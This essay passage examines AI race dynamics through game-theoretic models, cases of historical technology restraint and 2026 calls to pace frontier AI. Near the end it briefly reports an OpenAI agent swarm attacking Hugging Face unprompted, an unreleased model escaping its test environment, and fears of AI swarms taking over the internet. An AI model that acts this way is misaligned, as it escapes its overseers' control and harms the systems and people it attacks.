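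"Someone else will do it" is truer of some people than of others, because it depends on how easily they can be replaced. If there is a 10% chance each year that somebody else picks up an important idea, the average wait is ten years, and with Clancy's lower figures it is more than thirty. A programmer who does routine work may be easy to replace within a month. Drago thinks leading AI researchers are not, and cites reports that Meta offered more than a billion dollars to hire one of them.

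Barnett and colleagues can accept all of this, because they admit that delay may be possible. They argue that delay would be a mistake, since automation could bring enormous wealth and medical cures that extend billions of lives. That is a separate argument, and it depends on how the technology arrives and who controls it. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed there was a one in three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence level within twenty years. People could still have other income, but Barnett thought they might also lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. If so, the outcome could depend as much on the laws in force when full automation arrives as on the technology itself.

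In a 2010 essay that Schneider quotes in *Shells and peripherals*, the historian Leo Marx wrote that technology as such "makes nothing happen", but that people have come to treat it as an agent with a will of its own. He objected that this relieves citizens of the burden of making decisions. A belief that a technology is inevitable can be a convenient excuse and still be true, but his objection gives us a reason to check such claims carefully when they come from people who profit from them, including those at Drago's company and Mechanize.

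Dafoe thinks that competition leaves societies little choice in the long run, but that people should still put their effort where it can make a difference. In Victorian Britain, campaigning for better train brakes would have been worthwhile, while campaigning to abolish the railways would have been a waste of time. George Westinghouse patented an automatic brake for whole trains in 1872, but many British companies put off paying to fit one. In June 1889, part of a crowded excursion train rolled backwards down a hill near Armagh and hit the train behind, killing about eighty people. Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains that summer.

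## Why one party's restraint often fails

Until Parliament acted in 1889, a British railway company that fitted automatic brakes took on an expense its rivals could avoid. The new law removed this disadvantage by making every company pay for them. Often no such law covers all the developers of a new technology, especially if they work in different countries. A developer that holds back must then rely on unilateral restraint, which means deciding to slow down or abstain without a binding agreement that others will do the same. This is difficult because of race dynamics, the pressure each developer feels to go faster or take more risk because others may get there first.

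### Enforcement or assurance

Imagine two developers, North and South, who can each race towards a powerful technology or go slowly. The table shows how good each outcome is for them, with North's payoff first.

| | South goes slowly | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North goes slowly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| North races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If South goes slowly, North gets 4 by racing and only 3 by going slowly. If South races, North gets 1 by racing and 0 by going slowly. So North does better by racing, whatever South does, and the same is true of South. They both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 if both had gone slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the same structure as the commuters' traffic jam.

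Trust doesn't solve the problem, because North gains by racing even if it is sure that South will go slowly. A shared wish for a slower pace doesn't solve it either. Many people in the AI industry seem to have that wish. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites a July 2026 statement, "Pacing the frontier", that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a rushed product.

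| | South goes slowly | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North goes slowly | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| North races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

North now does best by copying South. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but who are each tempted to chase a passing hare. The game has two equilibria, one in which both developers go slowly and one in which both race.

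What North should do depends on how likely it thinks South is to go slowly. If that probability is q, going slowly is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth

2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q

Going slowly is better for a developer when the probability that the other developer will also go slowly is more than 50%. At 60%, the expected payoff is 1.8 for going slowly and 1.6 for racing. At 40%, it is 1.2 for going slowly and 1.4 for racing. Two developers who would both prefer to go slowly may therefore race because each doubts that the other will go slowly.

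The prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement. If someone fines each racer more than 1, going slowly becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does. The stag hunt calls only for assurance, since each developer will go slowly once it has good evidence that the other is doing so. An inspector who can't punish anyone could solve the stag hunt, but would make no difference to a prisoner's dilemma that the developers face only once.

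Whether real developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous racing is. If any race in the first table, even by one developer, has a chance r of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing, racing alone is worth 4(1 − r). When r is above 25%, that is less than the 3 each developer gets if both go slowly, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If r is 50%, going slowly is the better choice as long as the other developer has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same. So two people who agree about their rival's intentions may still disagree about whether to race, because one of them thinks the technology is safer.

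However, danger alone doesn't end the race. If South is certain to race and North would add no further risk by joining, North still does slightly better by racing.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

Real developers also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for several teams trying to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has some capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
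2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first.
4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The letter e stands for enmity. At 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and at 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When μ is high, a team can gain little ground that way.

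For example, two teams might know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6, the weaker one can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.4, for a payoff of just under 0.4. If it lets the stronger team win, it gets 0.6(1 − e), where e is enmity. That payoff is 0 when enmity is 1 and 0.48 when enmity is 0.2, so the weaker team will cut its safety if enmity is high but not if it is low.

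To stay ahead, the leader has to choose a level of safety at which the other team no longer wants to overtake it. If Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, that level is

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. In this example the advantage is 0.2. With enmity at 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5, the chance is 60%, and at 0.2 the leader can be completely safe.

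Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, have to work with averages. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut simply adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

again up to a maximum of 1. When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take more risk.

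With μ at 1.5, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, and lower enmity between teams always makes it safer. Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes it more dangerous, because it gives teams reasons to take risks that they wouldn't otherwise have. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to be less cautious.

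Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for cutting corners. Secrecy about capabilities also helps in their model, but they point out that it can make trust harder to build.

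The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and don't measure any real danger. In the model, the teams compete only once, they know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds, and every precaution slows them down. In practice, some safety work makes a product more useful, so teams are less tempted to skip it. The result about information concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, so it gives no reason to hide their safety precautions from an inspector.

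### Later models and an experiment

Later work has changed many of these assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise by developers to share any enormous profits they make from AI. A team that will get part of the winner's profits has less reason to fear losing, so the promise works rather like lower enmity.

Other researchers divided the race into many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful teams spend resources on precautions and move more slowly, while careless teams bear the risk of a setback themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that a careless team will be found out, in which case nobody adopts its product.

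For example, suppose two teams share a market worth 10 per round in proportion to their speed. A careless team moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one, and precautions cost 0.5. Against a careful rival, a team earns 4.5 by being careful and 6 by being careless. But if a careless team has a 25% chance of being found out and earning nothing, it also earns 4.5 on average. Customers can therefore help discourage carelessness, as a regulator would, if they discover the problem before it causes a disaster.

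Shared danger plays a larger part in models from 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effects of impatience, the contest for first place, and the harm a disaster would do to others. A developer without rivals might still be impatient or ignore harm to outsiders, in which case ending the race would remove only part of the danger.

The same paper summarises two other models from 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when an industry with fixed resources splits into more firms, it puts more of those resources into speed, which fits the earlier result about extra teams. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that decide how fast to advance when getting too far ahead of safety could be disastrous for both. They find that the firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

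Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace, because firms in a long contest can agree to slow down only if they would notice someone speeding up. The apparent conflict with *Racing to the Precipice* arises because that paper models a single contest, in which a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut corners.

People seem to respond to their position in a race as well as to the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies repeatedly choose between Safe, which moves a company forward by 1, and Unsafe, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Unsafe always has a better immediate payoff, but each use adds to the risk that the company will lose everything at the end, including the prize.

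In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their rival's previous choices into account, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose Unsafe. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Companies and governments have far more at stake than players in a game, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the result suggests that a developer who pulls far ahead may make its rivals more reckless.

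### Whether racing pays even for the winner

Much of the argument about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that the case for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They reply that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

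*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for the United States. The United States could lose the race to China. The race could also start a war, partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Finally, whoever finishes first might lose control of the system it has built.

Some analysts are less worried about war. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would soon erase any lead. These are good reasons to doubt that the winner could dominate the world, but they are also reasons to think winning is less valuable. Someone who wants to race because the prize is overwhelming can't use these arguments to show that a rival would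 let them win peacefully.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast is not clearly in the racers' own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. If these arguments are right, the payoffs look more like those of the stag hunt, and countries need assurance that others will hold back more than they need to sacrifice their own interests.

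The usual argument against American restraint is that China would race anyway. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing say this more often than they argue that racing would be worthwhile even if it provoked China to race too. The claim matters because, in both tables, a developer who is certain that its rival will race should race too. But "anyway" means that China would race whatever the United States did, which is a stronger claim than that China will probably race. If China would race only because it saw the United States racing, American restraint could change the outcome.

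### The unilateralist's curse

People can also build a dangerous technology without any rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider groups whose members all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. The unilateralist's curse is that if any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group.

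Suppose ten laboratories know how to make a virus more contagious. Each will do so only if it thinks the research would bring more benefit than harm. In fact it would do more harm, but each laboratory has an independent 10% chance of getting this wrong and going ahead. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead with a dangerous project. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%, and with twenty laboratories it would be 88%. This can happen even if none of them is greedy, afraid of losing, unusually bad at judging risk or biased towards action, because one laboratory's mistake is enough for the project to go ahead even when all the others hold back.

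Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The hydrogen bomb is a less clear case. Only four governments are thought to have known its design until the late 1970s, when staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy kept the public from scrutinising policy.

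Assurance doesn't solve this problem, since the laboratory that goes ahead isn't worried about what the others will do. Sharing evidence may help, because it can reveal the mistake. A laboratory can also ask what it should believe if it turns out to be the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as another remedy. If the ten laboratories voted, the chance that at least six would wrongly support the research would be about 1 in 7,000.

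These figures depend on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed study, they might all go ahead or all hold back, and the vote would offer little protection.

The curse can also stop people from doing something good. If a treaty needs ten signatures and each government has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has a 65% chance of failing. An agreement to hold back a technology can therefore fail because too many governments can block it.

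*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without everyone else's approval. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, whose case supports this view. He leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed it. They reply that we may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that defiance may have done good because past societies deferred too much to authority. They also note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo a mistake, which seems the most useful distinction. For example, a city can let many people open unusual restaurants because the bad ones will close, but people can't recall a contagious virus after releasing it.

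### How restraint can last

The prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape if the same developers keep meeting. Suppose North and South play it every year, and each goes slowly until the other races, then races from then on. A developer that breaks the truce gets 4 that year but only 1 a year afterwards, instead of 3 a year. If d is the chance that the game continues for another year, keeping the truce is at least as good when

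3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d)

This holds if d is at least one-third. If cheating goes unnoticed for a year, the cheater gets 4 twice, and d must be at least 58%. Inspections can therefore help even when the inspectors cannot punish anyone, because they let the other developer retaliate sooner.

The threat works only while both sides expect the contest to continue. If North thinks the next AI system will settle it for good, North has little reason to fear what South will do next year. A truce may therefore be most likely to break down just before the most dangerous step.

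One state's restraint can also fail in military competition. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting their weapons, but only if neither becomes so weak that the other would rather go to war. A state that spends heavily to deter its neighbour also benefits less from peace, so war becomes relatively more attractive to it. The neighbour then needs more arms to deter it. This can happen even if each state knows exactly what the other wants, so better information about intentions wouldn't fully solve the problem.

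A leader can exercise some restraint without any agreement. A laboratory nine months ahead could spend eight months on testing and still finish first, if it knew how far ahead it was and nobody stole its work. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the experiment with Safe and Unsafe choices suggests that the laboratory's rivals might take more risks to catch up.

When a laggard holds back, the technology arrives just as soon, but the leader may have more room to be careful. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, suppose three teams have publicly known capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and enmity is 1. If the middle team openly withdraws, the leader's advantage over its nearest rival grows from 0.2 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 40%. Anyone who argues that "someone else will build it" should therefore also consider whether withdrawing would let that developer take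 more care.

### When belief in a race creates one

In the stag hunt, North races if it thinks South is probably racing, even if South had planned to go slowly. South then sees North racing and races too, which makes North's belief look correct. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) therefore examines the risks of describing AI development as a race as well as the risks of an actual race.

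Fear of a rival helped start the first nuclear weapons projects. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might be used to make a bomb, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he confided in colleagues and started the British project. Rotblat later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

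In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of a huge state project to build it. The government was more interested in getting businesses to use AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh calling the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

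A secret project wouldn't appear in published plans. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan includes exploring ways to develop it. But in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The two countries do compete in AI, though perhaps not for the same thing.

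The belief in a race has had a clearer effect in the United States. Lawfare reports that when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI, he said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment between AI and people. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* makes almost the same choice when it cuts safety to stay ahead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that governments should minimise regulation to outrun their adversaries.

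Some people who promote this view also profit from it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website which warned that a California safety bill would help China take the lead. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a vast AGI project, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such warnings may still be true, so they need checking against what China is doing.

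Evidence that American talk has made China race is much weaker. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a Cambridge University essay collection warning that the idea of an AI arms race could become self-fulfilling, but the warning isn't evidence that it has. Transformer reports one suggestive incident. In the summer of 2025, the American government declared in the first line of a published plan that the country was racing for global dominance in AI. A participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

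*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Exposing the fiction about China wouldn't end that race, because each company would still fear the others. But unlike two countries, these companies share a government, which could impose the same safety rules on all of them, as Parliament did with railway brakes. The most common argument against doing so is that China would reach AGI first.

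## Technologies people tried to hold back

People have tried to hold back many technologies, with varying results. If nobody could stop a technology, all of these attempts should have failed. Some attempts were also harder than others, because going without a machine that nobody has built is much easier than giving up a profitable product or a working weapon.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, made refrigerators safer in the 1930s because they don't catch fire or poison people, unlike the gases they replaced. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica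 was disappearing every spring.

In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments soon tightened this to a full phase-out, by 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and CFC production has almost ended.

The temptation to cheat on the Montreal Protocol was fairly weak. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, got only about 2% of its sales from them and hoped to sell the substitutes. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for phasing out CFCs.

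Cheating was also easy to detect, since anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down.

### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers thought that a country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones, and that weaker countries might copy such a cheap weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans states from developing or keeping these weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

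The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

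The convention's main weakness was that compliance was hard to verify, because vaccine factories and weapons factories can use much the same equipment. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If they did assume this, the convention lacked the assurance that makes restraint possible in a stag hunt, although Soviet leaders might have cheated even with that assurance.

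The ban still had some effect. No government now admits to wanting biological weapons, and a government that builds them in secret can't easily use them to threaten anyone.

### Fewer nuclear powers than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four at the time, and there are nine today. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which he says they abandoned. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs.

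Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear materials. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology. It is hard to make bomb fuel without large plants and unusual equipment, which inspectors can look for. They can still miss these, as they did in Iraq before 1991. The United States also promised to defend many countries, which gave them a substitute for having their own nuclear weapons. When South Korea and Taiwan tried to build bombs anyway, it put heavy pressure on them to stop.

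Restraint on nuclear weapons is the best evidence against the claim that nobody can stop a technology, because the weapons bring an obvious military advantage. But the restraint applied mainly to their spread. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building them, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. Dafoe's theory of military competition fits this part of the record better, since the strongest rivals kept the weapon and most of the countries that gave it up had a powerful protector or no pressing enemy.

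### Cloned babies and mirror-image bacteria

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned an adult sheep. The clone, Dolly, was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries have since banned reproductive cloning in humans, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. The United States still has no federal law that specifically bans it, but nobody is known to have cloned a human baby.

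Companies now use cloning to produce horses and pets for sale. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported two cloned monkeys, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a fertility clinic, and people who want children usually have other options. A government that allowed human cloning would also gain no advantage over its rivals for decades, if ever.

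People have shown restraint at an even earlier stage with mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

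Nobody is known to have made a mirror organism since. So far this is only weak evidence of restraint, because the scientists thought making one would take at least a decade anyway. Holding back has also meant giving up very little, since chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, without building an organism.

### Temptations that people resisted

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that such restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and much medical research. Her examples also show that restraint can be a mistake. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year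 worldwide.

She also thinks the economic incentive to develop a useful invention is often weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The delay shows that people can leave a very valuable invention undeveloped for years, though it is not an example of restraint, since nobody was trying to prevent penicillin.

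Coordination doesn't always need a treaty. Grace points out that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, though many people find them prettier than modern ones. Nobody enforces this norm, but anyone who broke it would look odd. Social norms may restrain human cloning in a somewhat similar way, since a scientist who produced a cloned baby would risk their career even in a country with no law against it.

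AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter definition, looking for cases where somebody expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. DuPont would not clearly qualify, because it could sell substitutes. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three cases that the researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated.

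Geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in reduced warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. Many countries have forgone nuclear power, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but ethics boards and medical norms prevented them.

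Norms were powerful in all three cases, particularly when regulators enforced them. Regulators tend to be cautious because they get blamed for approving something that causes a disaster, but rarely for blocking something useful. Limiting a technology's use can also hold back its development. After about 1970, companies built fewer nuclear reactors, so they had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply, which made reactors even less attractive.

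Norms can also weaken quickly. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

The biggest doubt about these cases is who would have received the money. Cooling the planet would be worth trillions of dollars to humanity, but a company that did it couldn't charge everyone who benefited. AI Impacts therefore can't tell whether the financial incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI is different because a company can charge for each use of a model.

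AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that regulation can prevent an innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading. During the pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was in the West. So restraint in the leading countries can matter even when others refuse to join, as long as they can't easily do the work themselves.

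### Comparing the cases

Maas's list of cases is much longer. It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive dust as a weapon, and a bomb with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima. It also includes Japan's limits on firearms and mechanised sawmills in England, which people avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. At one stage Maas had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

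We can't learn from such a list how often restraint works. If people have restrained themselves 160 times, that would be 80% of 200 tempting dangerous technologies, but less than 1% of 20,000. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and choosing promising ones. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and several kinds of weapon only as plausible cases that nobody on the project has investigated.

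Some of the technologies counted as successes of restraint may have been abandoned because they worked badly. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the electric cars' heavy batteries and short range may explain more of it. Such cases are little evidence of whether people could give up a technology that works well.

Maas suspects that the bias runs mostly the other way, toward undercounting restraint. People remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, but forget the designs they abandoned. Historians may also assume that a cancelled project could never have worked, and so miss a decision to hold back. This is plausible, but counting only successes would leave out failures such as the 1899 declaration in which European powers renounced shells filled with poison gas. Germany released chlorine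 from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain replied with its own gas five months later.

The five main cases are a selection as well, but they differ in useful ways. The table compares them with AI.

| Technology | Advantage to a party that breaks ranks | Checking compliance | Who must hold back | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Small | Easy, from air samples | A limited number of producers | Good | Almost complete phase-out |
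| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Very hard | Any state with suitable laboratories | Other weapons | Large secret violation |
| Nuclear weapons | Large | Possible, with gaps | A few dozen capable states | Protection by an ally | Nine nuclear powers |
| Human cloning | Small | Hard before a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Other fertility treatment | No confirmed birth |
| Mirror bacteria | Very small so far | Hard | A few specialised laboratories | Individual mirror molecules | None known, after two years |
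| AI | Very large | Easy to find data centres, hard to see what they do | A few leaders, with others close behind | Less capable AI | Short delays so far |

Restraint seems to be much easier when a technology has good substitutes and offers only a small advantage. Verification matters most when the advantage is large, because each party then has a stronger reason to suspect the others. Cloning shows that people can hold back for decades with almost no verification if few of them want to go ahead. But five cases can't show how much each factor contributes, particularly since nearly all the favourable factors were present in the case of CFCs.

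AI has few of these advantages. Maas writes that states and companies found it easier to abandon projects that were far from completion, uncertain to pay off and useless until finished, and that often one institution controlled the whole effort or the public disliked the idea. AI, by contrast, makes money at every stage and has many developers. AI Impacts points out that inspectors would soon recognise a half-built nuclear power plant, but might struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a ban that worked as well as the limits on nuclear weapons would not be enough.

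### From the pause letter to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company that year, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But by September 2026, when he published the essay, two things had convinced him that companies had to improve their models more slowly. AI was speeding up the development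 of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two depend on other companies and governments.

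Rivals were unusually supportive. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed work but the direction was correct. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had already reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment.

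Other executives objected. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought each company should ensure the safety of its own models, and that potential liability for harm already gave it good reason to. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said market forces made new laws unnecessary. But liability is a poor deterrent when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, and market forces did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but didn't want a handful of companies to control it.

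The Chinese response was much colder. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Lizzi Lee, a China analyst, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

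The Montreal Protocol offered poorer countries money and extra time to join, whereas Amodei's plan offers China a safer world in which it remains behind in AI. China might still accept, since an uncontrolled AI could harm it too. By November the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the chip restrictions make it harder to persuade Beijing to agree, even if they also give the United States more time.

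### A six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

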